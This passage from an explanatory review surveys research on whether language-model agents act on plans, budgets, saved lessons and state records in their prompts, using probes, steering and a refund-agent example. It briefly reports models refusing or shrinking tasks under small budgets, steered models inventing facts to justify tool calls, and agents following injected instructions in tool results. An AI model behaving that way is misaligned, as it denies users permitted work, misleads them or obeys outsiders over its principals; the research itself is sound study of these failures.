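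Agents may struggle to use a budget because they misjudge how much work is left. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed saved runs to five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, with the cumulative usage shown at each turn. In all four environments, every model underestimated the remaining usage more often than it overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models usually still predicted success when 60% of the budget was gone. Stopping a run whenever the model judged the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

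Some newer models do seem to respond to the number itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token countdown for models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The countdown is advisory, so the model can exceed the budget. Anthropic warns developers that if a bookkeeping mistake makes the displayed remainder fall too fast, Claude wraps up before it has used its real budget. A budget that is clearly too small can also make the model refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop partway. Anthropic gives no measurements, but the bookkeeping mistake changes only the number, so the mere presence of a countdown can't explain the early finish.

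## Do agents follow the plans and saved lessons in their prompts?

Agents often depart from the plans in their prompts, and changing the content of a general lesson saved from earlier tasks usually makes little difference to how well they do. But altering a plan can sharply change an agent's success rate, even when the agent wasn't following the plan closely. Plans are also harder to study than most flags and counters, because an agent that seems to follow a plan may only be doing what it learned to do in training.

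### Scoring a run against its plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source harness for fixing software bugs. Its standard prompt contains a four-phase plan: navigate to the relevant code (N), reproduce the bug with a new test (R), patch the code (P), and validate the patch with tests (V). No code enforces the plan. Liu and colleagues tested four models on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, using eight versions of the plan, and repeated the comparison on a small set of bugs from a harder benchmark.

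They turned each run into a sequence of letters and scored it like this:

```
phase score     = plan phases that occur / phases in the plan
order score     = most phases whose first occurrences
                  follow the plan's order / phases in the plan
addition score  = phases in the plan
                  / (phases in the plan + other kinds of phase that occur)
compliance      = (phase score × order score × addition score)^(1/3)
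```

Suppose an agent writes a test that reproduces the bug (R), looks through the code (N), patches it (P), runs the project's existing tests (G, which is not in the plan) and submits. Three of the four planned phases occur, so the phase score is 0.75. At most two are in the planned order (N before P, or R before P), so the order score is 0.5. G is the one addition, so the score for additions is 4/5, or 0.8. Compliance is the cube root of 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8, about 0.67.

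With the standard plan, the four models scored as follows:

| Model | Bugs fixed | Compliance when fixed | Compliance when not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the existing tests scores 0.93, so Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, followed the plan almost perfectly. GPT-5 mini and the DeepSeek models often skipped the reproduction phase.

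Within each model, compliance with the plan was nearly the same in successful and failed runs. The gap was wider on the hardest bugs for GPT-5 mini (0.83 in successful runs vs. 0.68 in failed ones) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.88 vs. 0.64). But a run that breaks down early will skip phases and fail, so the wider gap doesn't show that following the plan helped.

### Habits that look like obedience

Liu and colleagues then deleted the plan, leaving only a general instruction to fix the bug. Devstral-small still mostly navigated the code, reproduced the bug, patched it and validated the patch, in that order. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence but often didn't reproduce the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigating to patching.

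Devstral-small's high compliance is therefore weak evidence that it was following the text. The plan describes how programmers normally fix bugs, and models learn from a lot of programmers' work. Several other popular harnesses contain nearly the same plan, so some models may have trained on runs that followed it. Standard practice could cause both the plan and the behavior, just as the history could cause both the flag and the action in the refund example.

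A plan that conflicts with the model's habits is a better test of whether the model follows plans. In one version, Liu and colleagues moved the patch ahead of reproduction, making the order N P R V. In successful runs, Devstral-small still completed nearly every phase, but its order score fell from 0.99 to 0.75. A run that keeps the old order scores 0.75 against the new plan, so the model seems to have ignored the change almost completely.

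DeepSeek-V3 often went directly from navigation to patching, as the new plan required, but it also did this without a plan. The number of bugs it fixed rose from 191 to 196, but its success rate barely changed (38.3% to 38%) on the bugs that gave the same result each time under the standard plan. There is little sign that either model changed its order of work because the plan changed.

Compliance also fell by an average of 13% on the harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose bugs are less likely to be in the models' training data. Some compliance may therefore come from familiarity, but the comparison used only 31 bugs, and the extra difficulty alone could have caused the drop.

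### Removing and adding phases

Other versions of the plan left out one phase or added one. This is how each affected success, compared with the standard plan:

| Change | Devstral-small | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan removed | Small drop | Small drop | Large drop | Largest drop |
| Reproduction removed | Clear drop | Clear drop | Drop | Severe drop |
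| Validation removed | Milder drop than without reproduction | Large drop | Slight drop | Lowest success of the four |
| Existing tests added at start and end | Minimal drop | Minimal drop | Larger drop | Very low success |
| Summary of changes added at end | Little change | Little change | Little change | Large drop |

Small differences here may be chance, because repeated runs with the same plan also differed significantly. The larger differences show that the text of the plan affects even models with strong habits. GPT-5 mini's performance dropped little when the whole plan was removed but a lot when only the validation phase was removed, perhaps because a list of phases implies that the list is complete.

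The results for reproduction support this. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced many bugs when the plan omitted that phase, but they did so less consistently than with no plan. (Omitting a phase doesn't forbid it, so the addition score treats these runs as deviations even though the agent disobeyed nothing.)

A plan can also hurt an agent's performance. Each model consistently failed with a plan on between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed without one. In the cases Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent with the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test, then kept changing its patch without ever passing the test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. It may have memorized the fix in training, in which case the plan led it away from an answer it already knew.

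### Influence without obedience

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest overall compliance with the standard plan, at about 0.74 (GPT-5 mini was close, at 0.76), yet it lost the most when the plan was removed. From compliance alone, we would have expected R1 to lose the least.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can focus a model's reasoning even when the model doesn't carry out every phase. Without a plan, R1's runs were shorter and it often settled on a patch too soon. Their explanation is plausible, but changing the plan also disrupted R1's tool calls. When the plan left out reproduction, R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 cases, and the harness couldn't run them. The runs ended after repeated errors.

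Adding a summary phase to the end of the plan produced the same failure in 413 cases. The new phase only asked for a description of the finished work, so it was irrelevant to how R1 should call a tool at the start. The altered prompt clearly affected R1, but probably not through what the new phase asked it to do. Some of R1's drop in success without a plan could have a similar cause. A drop in success after an edit is therefore poor evidence that an agent was following the text, unless the experimenter also checks that its actions changed in the way the edit implies.

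Liu and colleagues reinserted the standard plan every five steps, and all four models succeeded more often. They attribute this to the reminders keeping the plan from getting lost among error messages and file contents. Yet compliance with the plan rose only slightly for DeepSeek-V3 (0.83 to 0.85 in successful runs) and hardly at all for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. In R1's failed runs, it fell from 0.72 to 0.42. The reminders may have helped by keeping agents out of irrelevant parts of the code, which the compliance scores don't measure. Inserting a neutral message every five steps instead would show whether the plan's content caused the improvement.

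### Plans the agent writes itself

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B follow their own plans. Each model wrote a plan for its task, then worked through the task one action at a time with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between.

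On household tasks, software bugs and one of two web benchmarks, the agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On the other web benchmark, WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68%. The checker's agreement with human reviewers was only fair, though about as good as the reviewers' agreement with each other.

The models followed longer plans less often. On household tasks, Gemma kept to 50% of its plans with four or five steps but only 5% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable, because longer plans have more steps to miss and one missed step breaks the whole plan. But if Gemma were equally likely to miss each step in both groups, we would expect it to keep to roughly 36% of the longer plans. A constant chance of missing each step explains most of DeepSeek's decline, from 37% to 21%.

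The plans also had little effect on success rates. On household tasks, writing a plan first raised DeepSeek's success rate from 44% to 48% and left Qwen's at 54%. On software bugs, DeepSeek's rate fell from 38% to 36% and Qwen's rose from 18% to 22%. This resembles the earlier experiment with the `update_plan` tool, where only the smallest model clearly fixed more bugs with a plan.

An agent may be right to abandon its plan. It wrote the plan before it had seen the files or searched the rooms, and it may since have learned something that made a step pointless. Oota and colleagues measured how well agents kept to their plans but didn't assess whether they had good reasons for leaving them.

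### Saved lessons

*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve by carrying stored text from one task to the next, with no change to the model's weights. The stored text takes two forms. Raw experience is a record of an earlier run, with its observations and actions. Condensed experience is a general lesson drawn from such runs, for example that the agent should refine its search terms when a search returns unrelated results.

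The study covered 13 models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nine sets of tasks. It used four existing systems:

- ExpeL collects past runs and lessons before testing, then leaves them fixed.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory as it works through new tasks.
- ReasoningBank does the same but stores only lessons.
- G-Memory shares past runs and lessons among several cooperating agents.

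Zhao and colleagues then damaged the stored text. They emptied the past runs, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with runs from unrelated tasks. They emptied the lessons, corrupted some of their words, or replaced them with irrelevant statements (such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion") or strings of symbols.

Here are some of the results for Qwen3-235B using G-Memory on ALFWorld's household tasks:

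| Stored text | Success |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% |
| The agents' own past runs emptied | 71.6% |
| Curated example runs replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8% |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 77.6% |

GPT-5.2 showed the same contrast. Shuffling the steps of the agents' own past runs cut its success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%, while changing the lessons had small and inconsistent effects. With ExpeL, the gap between raw and condensed experience persisted across Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models were no more sensitive to the content of lessons.

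Perhaps the lessons had little effect because the past runs already contained the same information. ReasoningBank avoids this problem because it stores no past runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered success in all four groups of web tasks. But replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols did little harm and sometimes helped slightly. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from having something in that part of the prompt, and only slightly from the content of the lessons.

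These experiments provide stronger evidence that agents can do without lessons than that lessons can't influence them. The corruption was often mild, and most of the lesson is still readable in the example that Zhao and colleagues provide. More importantly, none of the changes replaced a lesson with specific advice to do the opposite. Deleting the mixed refund agent's status block also made little difference, but changing its flag stopped many refunds.

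The large effects of raw experience also have a rival explanation. The agent can learn from past runs which commands the environment accepts and what a complete solution looks like. Examples from the wrong task could mislead it, whereas a row of symbols doesn't suggest any action.

### When a lesson does change an action

Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent completed without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them. They sorted the failures into three kinds: the lesson distracted the agent from its goal, the agent relied on an assumption that didn't fit the current page, or it reached a conclusion too early. For Qwen3-32B, distraction was the most common, accounting for 62% to 79% of failures depending on the type of website. These percentages cover only tasks that went from success to failure, and some of those would have changed by chance.

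In one example, a customer asked how much refund to expect, including shipping, for an order canceled in 2022. The agent's memory included a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible. The agent cited this lesson in its reasoning, didn't open the order, and reported $2,126.32. Without its saved lessons, it opened a different order and reported $365.42.

Zhao and colleagues count the second answer as correct, but another of their examples dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so the lesson may not have caused the wrong answer. The lesson does appear to have stopped the agent from checking the details. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, Qwen3-8B checked a file's lock less often when its own outdated note was in the prompt.

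### Changing one decisive value

A more direct test of whether an agent uses a record is to change one fact that should change its decision. *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (Pan and Chen, 2026) does this with a benchmark called SciValidityBench. Its 64 task templates generate short histories of scientific projects, and the model has to choose what the evidence permits.

In one kind of task, a researcher fixes the analysis plan and looks at the results, in either order. The result can confirm a hypothesis only if the plan came first; otherwise it is exploratory. Pan and Chen created pairs of histories that differ in one recorded value, such as this order, and checked whether the model's answer changed when it should have and stayed the same otherwise. A model that tends to give one answer can get one history in a pair right without using the record.

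They also compared ways of presenting the record. An event graph contained everything that had happened, and a compiled record spelled out what those events implied, such as that the researcher had seen the results too early. In a further test on 24 of the templates, they damaged the compiled record, then either repaired the damage or made a similar-sized edit to an irrelevant part. If a model uses the damaged part, the repair should help it more than the irrelevant edit does.

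| Model | Correct with event graph | Correct with compiled record | Pairs answered consistently | Advantage of the real repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 99.1% | 100% | 26.9 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.9% | 90.3% | 90.6% | 32.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 56.6% | 69.2% | 56.1% | 15.0 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.8% | 60.9% | 43.6% | -0.3 points |

(The consistency figures are for the compiled record.)

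Qwen3-14B responded to the decisive value every time, but Mistral-7B often didn't. On the tasks about seeing results too early, Mistral-7B chose correctly 51% of the time, close to what it would score by always giving the same answer, and responded correctly to the change in only 1% of pairs. Accuracy alone would not have shown that it was barely using the record.

Stating what the record implied helped all four smaller models. It helped GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 even more, by 47 to 49 points, so both must have scored below about 53% with the event graph. Strong models can also fail to draw the conclusion when given all the relevant facts. In 22 of the 64 templates, a value in the compiled record matched one of the available answers, so models could have answered by copying it. Without those templates, the four smaller models still gained between 8 and 15 points.

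Making a record more explicit can also draw attention to the wrong facts. Some tasks mentioned money already spent on a project, which shouldn't affect the choice. Qwen3-14B answered 100% of these correctly with the event graph but 92.5% with the compiled record, and Gemma's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

Each task required a single choice from a short list, and the models wrote no reasoning, so the results apply most closely to direct actions.

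### Why agents use some text and ignore other text

Prompt text has little effect when the agent can do the task without it. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B stored experience for two sets of general-knowledge questions. On the first set, it answered 62% correctly with the experience intact and 63% to 65% after each kind of damage. On the second, it answered 48% correctly with the experience intact and 43% to 47% with it damaged. Each set had only 100 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The past runs mattered a lot for household tasks but made no clear difference here, probably because the model already knew many of the answers.

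Specific text seems to matter more than general advice. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (Hayashi, Pang and colleagues, 2025), an agent tried to fix a software bug, summarized the attempt as a short plan, and tried the same bug again with that plan in its prompt. This consistently raised success on SWE-bench Verified across several models. The plan was condensed text, like the lessons in Zhao's study, but it described the bug the agent was about to fix. Condensed experience can therefore still be useful, although a higher success rate doesn't show which parts of the plan the agent used.

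Position probably matters too. Zhao and colleagues estimated how sensitive Qwen3 models' outputs were to each part of the prompt just before the final action. Lessons had the least influence, past runs had a moderate influence, and the current run dominated in the models' later layers. This fits the gains from repeating a plan every five steps, and the earlier finding that a checklist worked beside the user's request but not in the system prompt. But distance alone can't easily explain why agents used past runs more than lessons, since ExpeL puts the two next to each other.

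Trained habits can make a plan unnecessary or ineffective. Devstral-small reproduced bugs before patching them without being told to, and still did so when the plan put the patch first. A builder who tests only the standard order will see near-perfect compliance, and may be surprised when the agent ignores a plan with an unusual order.

In these experiments, a past run is usually longer than a lesson, more specific, and closer in form to the actions the agent has to take. An experimenter could separate the effects of these differences by keeping a lesson's length and position fixed while varying how specific it is and whether it matches what the model usually does.

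Removing a saved lesson such as "verify identity before large refunds" would probably change little for the refund agent, because the lesson is general and familiar. The agent would have more reason to use a specific lesson that the model couldn't have learned in training, such as that this shop sends coat refunds through a separate supplier. It would then be more likely to send a refund to the wrong place if the shop changed suppliers without updating the lesson. The agent also has more reason to use the flag `identity_verified = false` than the general lesson, because the flag is specific to the case, sits near the end of the prompt, and has a value that training can't provide.

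## When is the action decided, and what do the model's activations show?

Sometimes a model leans strongly toward an action before it writes any reasoning, and sometimes it settles on one only while writing. If the refund agent has nearly decided to refund the coat by the time it finishes reading the prompt, the flag in its status block has to influence that early leaning, and the reasoning may do little except justify it. If the agent decides while it reasons, the flag can still influence the decision at that stage.

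### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the list has 2,880 numbers.

The file-lock study used probes and patching. A probe learns to predict a fact, such as whether a file is locked, from the model's activations. Patching copies activations from one run into another. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

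Steering changes the activations while the model runs. A common recipe compares cases where the model called a tool with cases where it didn't:

```
v  = mean(activations | tool call) - mean(activations | no tool call)
h' = h + αv
```

Here h is the original activation, h' is the steered one, and α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away.

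A fact that a probe can read from the activations doesn't necessarily affect the action. The value of `identity_verified` is a token in the refund agent's prompt, so the model has to represent it to process the text. A probe could therefore read the flag perfectly even in the history-led agent, which ignores it. Because the flag and the tool result always agree in ordinary logs, a probe trained on those logs to predict refunds can't show which of the two the action depends on.

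Agents sometimes fail to use what their activations contain. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found reliable signals of whether a task needed a tool, even when the agent failed to act on them. In the file-lock task, the state that Mouseli and Moayedi could read out without reasoning also predicted the agent's actions only to a limited extent.

Steering and patching can test whether activations cause an action, but an edit that has no effect may have missed the place where the model stores the fact. An edit that changes the action may have done so by disrupting the model's processing in general, so researchers often compare it with a random edit of the same size.

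### Tool calls that probes predict before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests matched an available tool and others didn't. A probe applied just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would later call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

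The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time.

These scores alone don't show that the model had already decided. If a user asks for a song and the only tool is a volume control, the model will probably not call a tool, and a probe could predict that just by recognizing the mismatch. Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore also steered the models, using the averages from just before the reasoning. The table gives the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, with 100 requests per test.

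| Model | Benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | When2Call | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | BFCL | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues give the overall range as 7% to 79%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

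The reasoning often justified the change. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", the unsteered Qwen3-4B wrote that it could only adjust the volume. After steering, it wrote that the user might want the volume function, and set the volume to 100. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered and unsteered reasoning. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had induced a call from Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other 5, it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

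Steering the models away from tool calls more often produced hesitant reasoning. In response to a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, one steered model generated almost three times as much reasoning, including doubts about whether the city's name needed a state, and replied with a request for more details instead of searching.

The experiment doesn't quite show that the decision came before the reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning and its response. Steering also changed Qwen3-4B's decisions more often when the model reasoned than when it didn't, so part of the effect may have depended on the reasoning text.

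### An early answer can still change

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five older models that were not specially trained to reason, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question, and a probe read the activations at the last token before the reasoning. They also took 50 correct responses for each model and task, and replaced the reasoning with dots or with an edited version that implied the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

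| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly and the models rarely needed their reasoning, so they evidently had an answer before they started reasoning. But misleading reasoning changed most of those answers, so an answer can be present early without being final.

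The logic results suggest that a low probe score doesn't prove that a model works out its answer while reasoning. Cox and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the models doing so. But when dots replaced the reasoning, each model still gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. The models may have computed the answer only when they had to give it, after the token that the probe examined.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than equally large steering in unrelated directions. Some of the steered reasoning relied on an invented premise (in one case, that Lionel Messi plays basketball), and some drew the wrong conclusion from correct facts. But in a sample of 200 flipped responses, GPT-5-mini classified 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. Strong steering therefore seems to have harmed the models' reasoning in general, as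 well as changing their answers.

### The harness's text sets a default

An early leaning can also come from the harness. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, studied Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, so its first token reveals the decision. That token is either a marker that opens a tool call or the start of an ordinary reply. They built 500 pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. Asked to "write" a function, the model called a tool, and asked to "discuss" it, the model replied in text. (They kept only pairs in which the verb had this effect.)

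Gong and colleagues copied one layer's activations at the last token of the prompt from the "write" version to the "discuss" version. This produced a tool call in every test pair. They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a single vector. Adding it turned every text reply into a tool call, and subtracting it did the reverse.

The same vector worked less reliably in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Adding it made the model call a tool at 70.0% of the points where it would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

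Gong and colleagues removed parts of the harness's text to find out where the tendency to call tools came from. The table gives the average probability that the first token would open a tool call.

| Harness text in the prompt | Neutral request | Request to discuss or analyze |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool descriptions and call format | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role and tool descriptions | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
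| Role and call format | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Call format only | 1.00 | 0.995 |

The instructions for formatting a call made the model call a tool by default, and the tool descriptions made it more sensitive to what the user had asked for. The default applied only when there was a relevant task; the model called no tools on empty turns or unrelated questions. Inside the model, verbs like "discuss" worked mostly by suppressing the default, while verbs like "write" had little effect on it. Gong and colleagues found this asymmetry in all seven models they tested, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

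For an agent that acts directly, `identity_verified = false` may have to work like the verb "discuss", by holding back a tool call that the rest of the prompt encourages. If so, the same flag could stop a refund in one harness but not in another whose instructions encourage tool calls more strongly. Gong and colleagues tested verbs, not flags, and their measurements end at the first token, so their results don't show how reasoning would change the default.

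### Decisions that form during the reasoning

Mendi and Bent found little sign of an early decision in their Qwen3-8B agent, which follows a group conversation and chooses whether to speak or stay silent. Before the agent began reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664, barely better than a classifier given only the words of the conversation (0.631). The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

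The final score is hard to interpret because the model may have written its conclusion by then, and the probe may simply be detecting that. The filler test mentioned earlier avoids this problem. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without reasoning, this model speaks at almost every opportunity, so disrupting the format pushes it toward speaking regardless of the text's content. The 12.6-point difference is better evidence of the content's effect, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer than filler did to those the model made with all of it.

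The weak early signal also depends on the conversations used. Those probes used conversations shortened to three lines. On full conversations, the activations before the reasoning predicted the choice modestly better than the words did, but much worse than the activations at the end.

Researchers can also measure timing without activations, by rerunning an agent from a saved point. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, did this with agents that come across an outsider's instruction in a tool result. They saved each run at the moment the agent first read the instruction, then sampled the rest several times. This is how they measured what was already settled:

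```
share fixed at reading = variance of p(s) across saved points s
                         / (y × (1 - y))
```

p(s) is the probability that the agent follows the instruction from point s, and y is the overall rate at which it follows the instruction. The share is 1 if the agent always follows the instruction from half of the points and never from the others, and 0 if it follows the instruction with probability 0.5 from every point.

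For Qwen3-8B, the share was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. In one group of tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what had still been open, the first half settled 55%, and the first 70% settled 62%. Other models differed, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the share was only 0.52 even without reasoning. Some of what remains open may also be random variation in sampling rather than a later decision.

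### An agent that knows the state and still moves badly

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* compares what an agent's activations contain with what the agent does. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key on a 9-by-9 grid, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. On every turn, the prompt shows the whole grid and states whether the agent has the key, but includes no earlier moves. The model reasons, then moves left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 decisions from 200 runs.

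The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. Together, these readings give q, a probability for each possible state of the game. From the agent's own choices, the researchers also estimated how much it seemed to favor reaching each state. The gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best move, judged by these apparent beliefs and preferences:

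```
V(m) = average value of the state that move m leads to,
       weighted by the probabilities in q
gap  = V(best move) - V(move taken)
```

In the worked example, the agent moves right, which has an average value of 2.47. Moving up would have averaged 3.95, which is 1.48 higher. An agent that knew the true state before choosing would have averaged 5.34, which is 1.39 higher than moving up.

| Measure | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
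|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Probe accuracy: has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe accuracy: door open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Probe accuracy: exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |

(For the first column, the researchers made the model move without reasoning. The probe accuracies are for states that the probes hadn't seen in training.)

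Reasoning brought the agent's moves closer to what its apparent beliefs recommended, even though the probes decoded those beliefs less accurately afterwards. The improvement doesn't seem to come from a more accurate representation of the grid. The model may still have had the information, since the later probes examined only the last three tokens of the reasoning and the grid was still in the prompt. The measure of how closely moves matched beliefs is also rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing.

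Such estimates aren't needed for three of the failures, in which the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked.

### Commitment halfway through the text

To find out when the agent settled on a move, the researchers stopped its reasoning at up to 80 points and made it choose a move each time. They defined commitment as the first point after which the preferred move never changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning.

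At the start of its reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.34, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. It changed its preference six times on average before settling on a move, well after the reasoning began. When the reasoning contained a clear written conclusion, the preference had almost always settled before it, by a median of 523 tokens.

Factual corrections explain few of these changes of mind. Only 14 of 682 came with a change in whether the model correctly answered questions about nearby walls, the key and the door.

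The researchers then tried to change the move, first through the text and then through the activations:

| Change | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from another decision, up to about 90% of its length | 68.9% |
| One added sentence calling the second-choice move correct, model unsure | 100% |
| The same sentence, model almost certain | 62.5% |
| Steering vector added at the last 12 reasoning tokens | 3.6% |
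| Random vector of the same size | 3.6% |
| All activations at those tokens copied from another decision | 20.8% |

("Unsure" means that the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and "almost certain" means at least 0.95.)

Transplanting only the first tenth of the reasoning was enough to make the model favor the other decision's move, giving it a probability of about 0.6 or more, compared with less than 0.17 for the original move. This is perhaps because early reasoning mostly describes the grid, so the transplanted text included facts from the other decision. Telling the model to disregard the transplanted reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

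A neutral sentence changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time, so the added sentence's effect came mostly from its recommendation. Editing the activations had little effect, although activations at the same tokens predicted fairly well how decided the model was. The edits changed activations at no more than 12 tokens, and the model could still read the rest of its reasoning, typically well over a thousand tokens. The researchers caution that the edits' small effect doesn't prove that the model doesn't use this information.

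### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in task difficulty. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater*. On easy recall questions, a probe could read the final answer from the activations far earlier than a monitor could tell it from the text. On hard science questions with several steps, the models showed more genuine reasoning. Ending the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. This fits the argument that a model needs to write out only the computations that are too long for a single pass.

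Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to choose directly between speaking and staying silent, and a probe on that version scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything. A model can therefore decide early or late on the same task, depending on how it has learned to do it.

The type of decision also matters within a single model. Esakkiraja and colleagues could accurately predict gpt-oss-20b's tool calls before it did any reasoning. Cox and colleagues got much weaker predictions from the same model on three of their four tasks, and steering hardly changed its answers. On the grid, it started close to guessing. A model can often tell whether a tool suits a request by comparing the two in the prompt, but choosing a move may require planning a route around walls.

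The methods also measure different things. A probe ranks cases by which way the model leans, and it can rank them well even if some decisions later change. Forced choices measure what the model would do if it stopped reasoning now, and resampling measures how often the outcome could still differ. If a model starts with a leaning that usually survives its reasoning but is sometimes overturned, probes applied before the reasoning would score well, yet some reruns would end differently and misleading text could reverse the answer. Most of the results above fit this pattern, with a weaker leaning on harder tasks.

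The refund agent can look up `identity_verified` in its prompt, so the flag probably affects which action it leans toward before it writes anything. If the agent has to work out a trust level from 60 events, that level would probably affect the action mainly through the reasoning. To test this, an experimenter could edit a declared value and track the agent's leaning from the end of the prompt to the action. The grid study came closest to this test, since its prompt states whether the agent has the key, but it didn't test a false version of that line.

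## How can declared state be made binding?

In the experiments so far, a state record that appeared in the prompt alongside the full history often influenced the agent but rarely ruled an action out. A builder can make the record binding by having code read the state and limit which actions are executed, or by removing the history from the prompt so that past events can affect the next action only through the written state.

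### The refund agent as a state machine

A state machine lists the states a process can be in, the actions it permits in each, and the events that move it from one state to another. The shop's rules need three states:

| State | Permitted actions | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Find orders, refund items under $20, check identity, message the customer | A passed check leads to Verified, a second refund to Closed |
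| Verified | Find orders, refund any item, message the customer | A second refund leads to Closed |
| Closed | Find orders, message the customer | Nothing |

The harness stores the state outside the prompt and compares each action the model proposes with the list:

| State before | Proposed action | Result | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Refund the phone case, $12 | Goes through | Unverified |
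| Unverified | Refund the coat, $240 | Refused: no passed identity check | Unverified |
| Unverified | Check identity | Goes through, details match | Verified |
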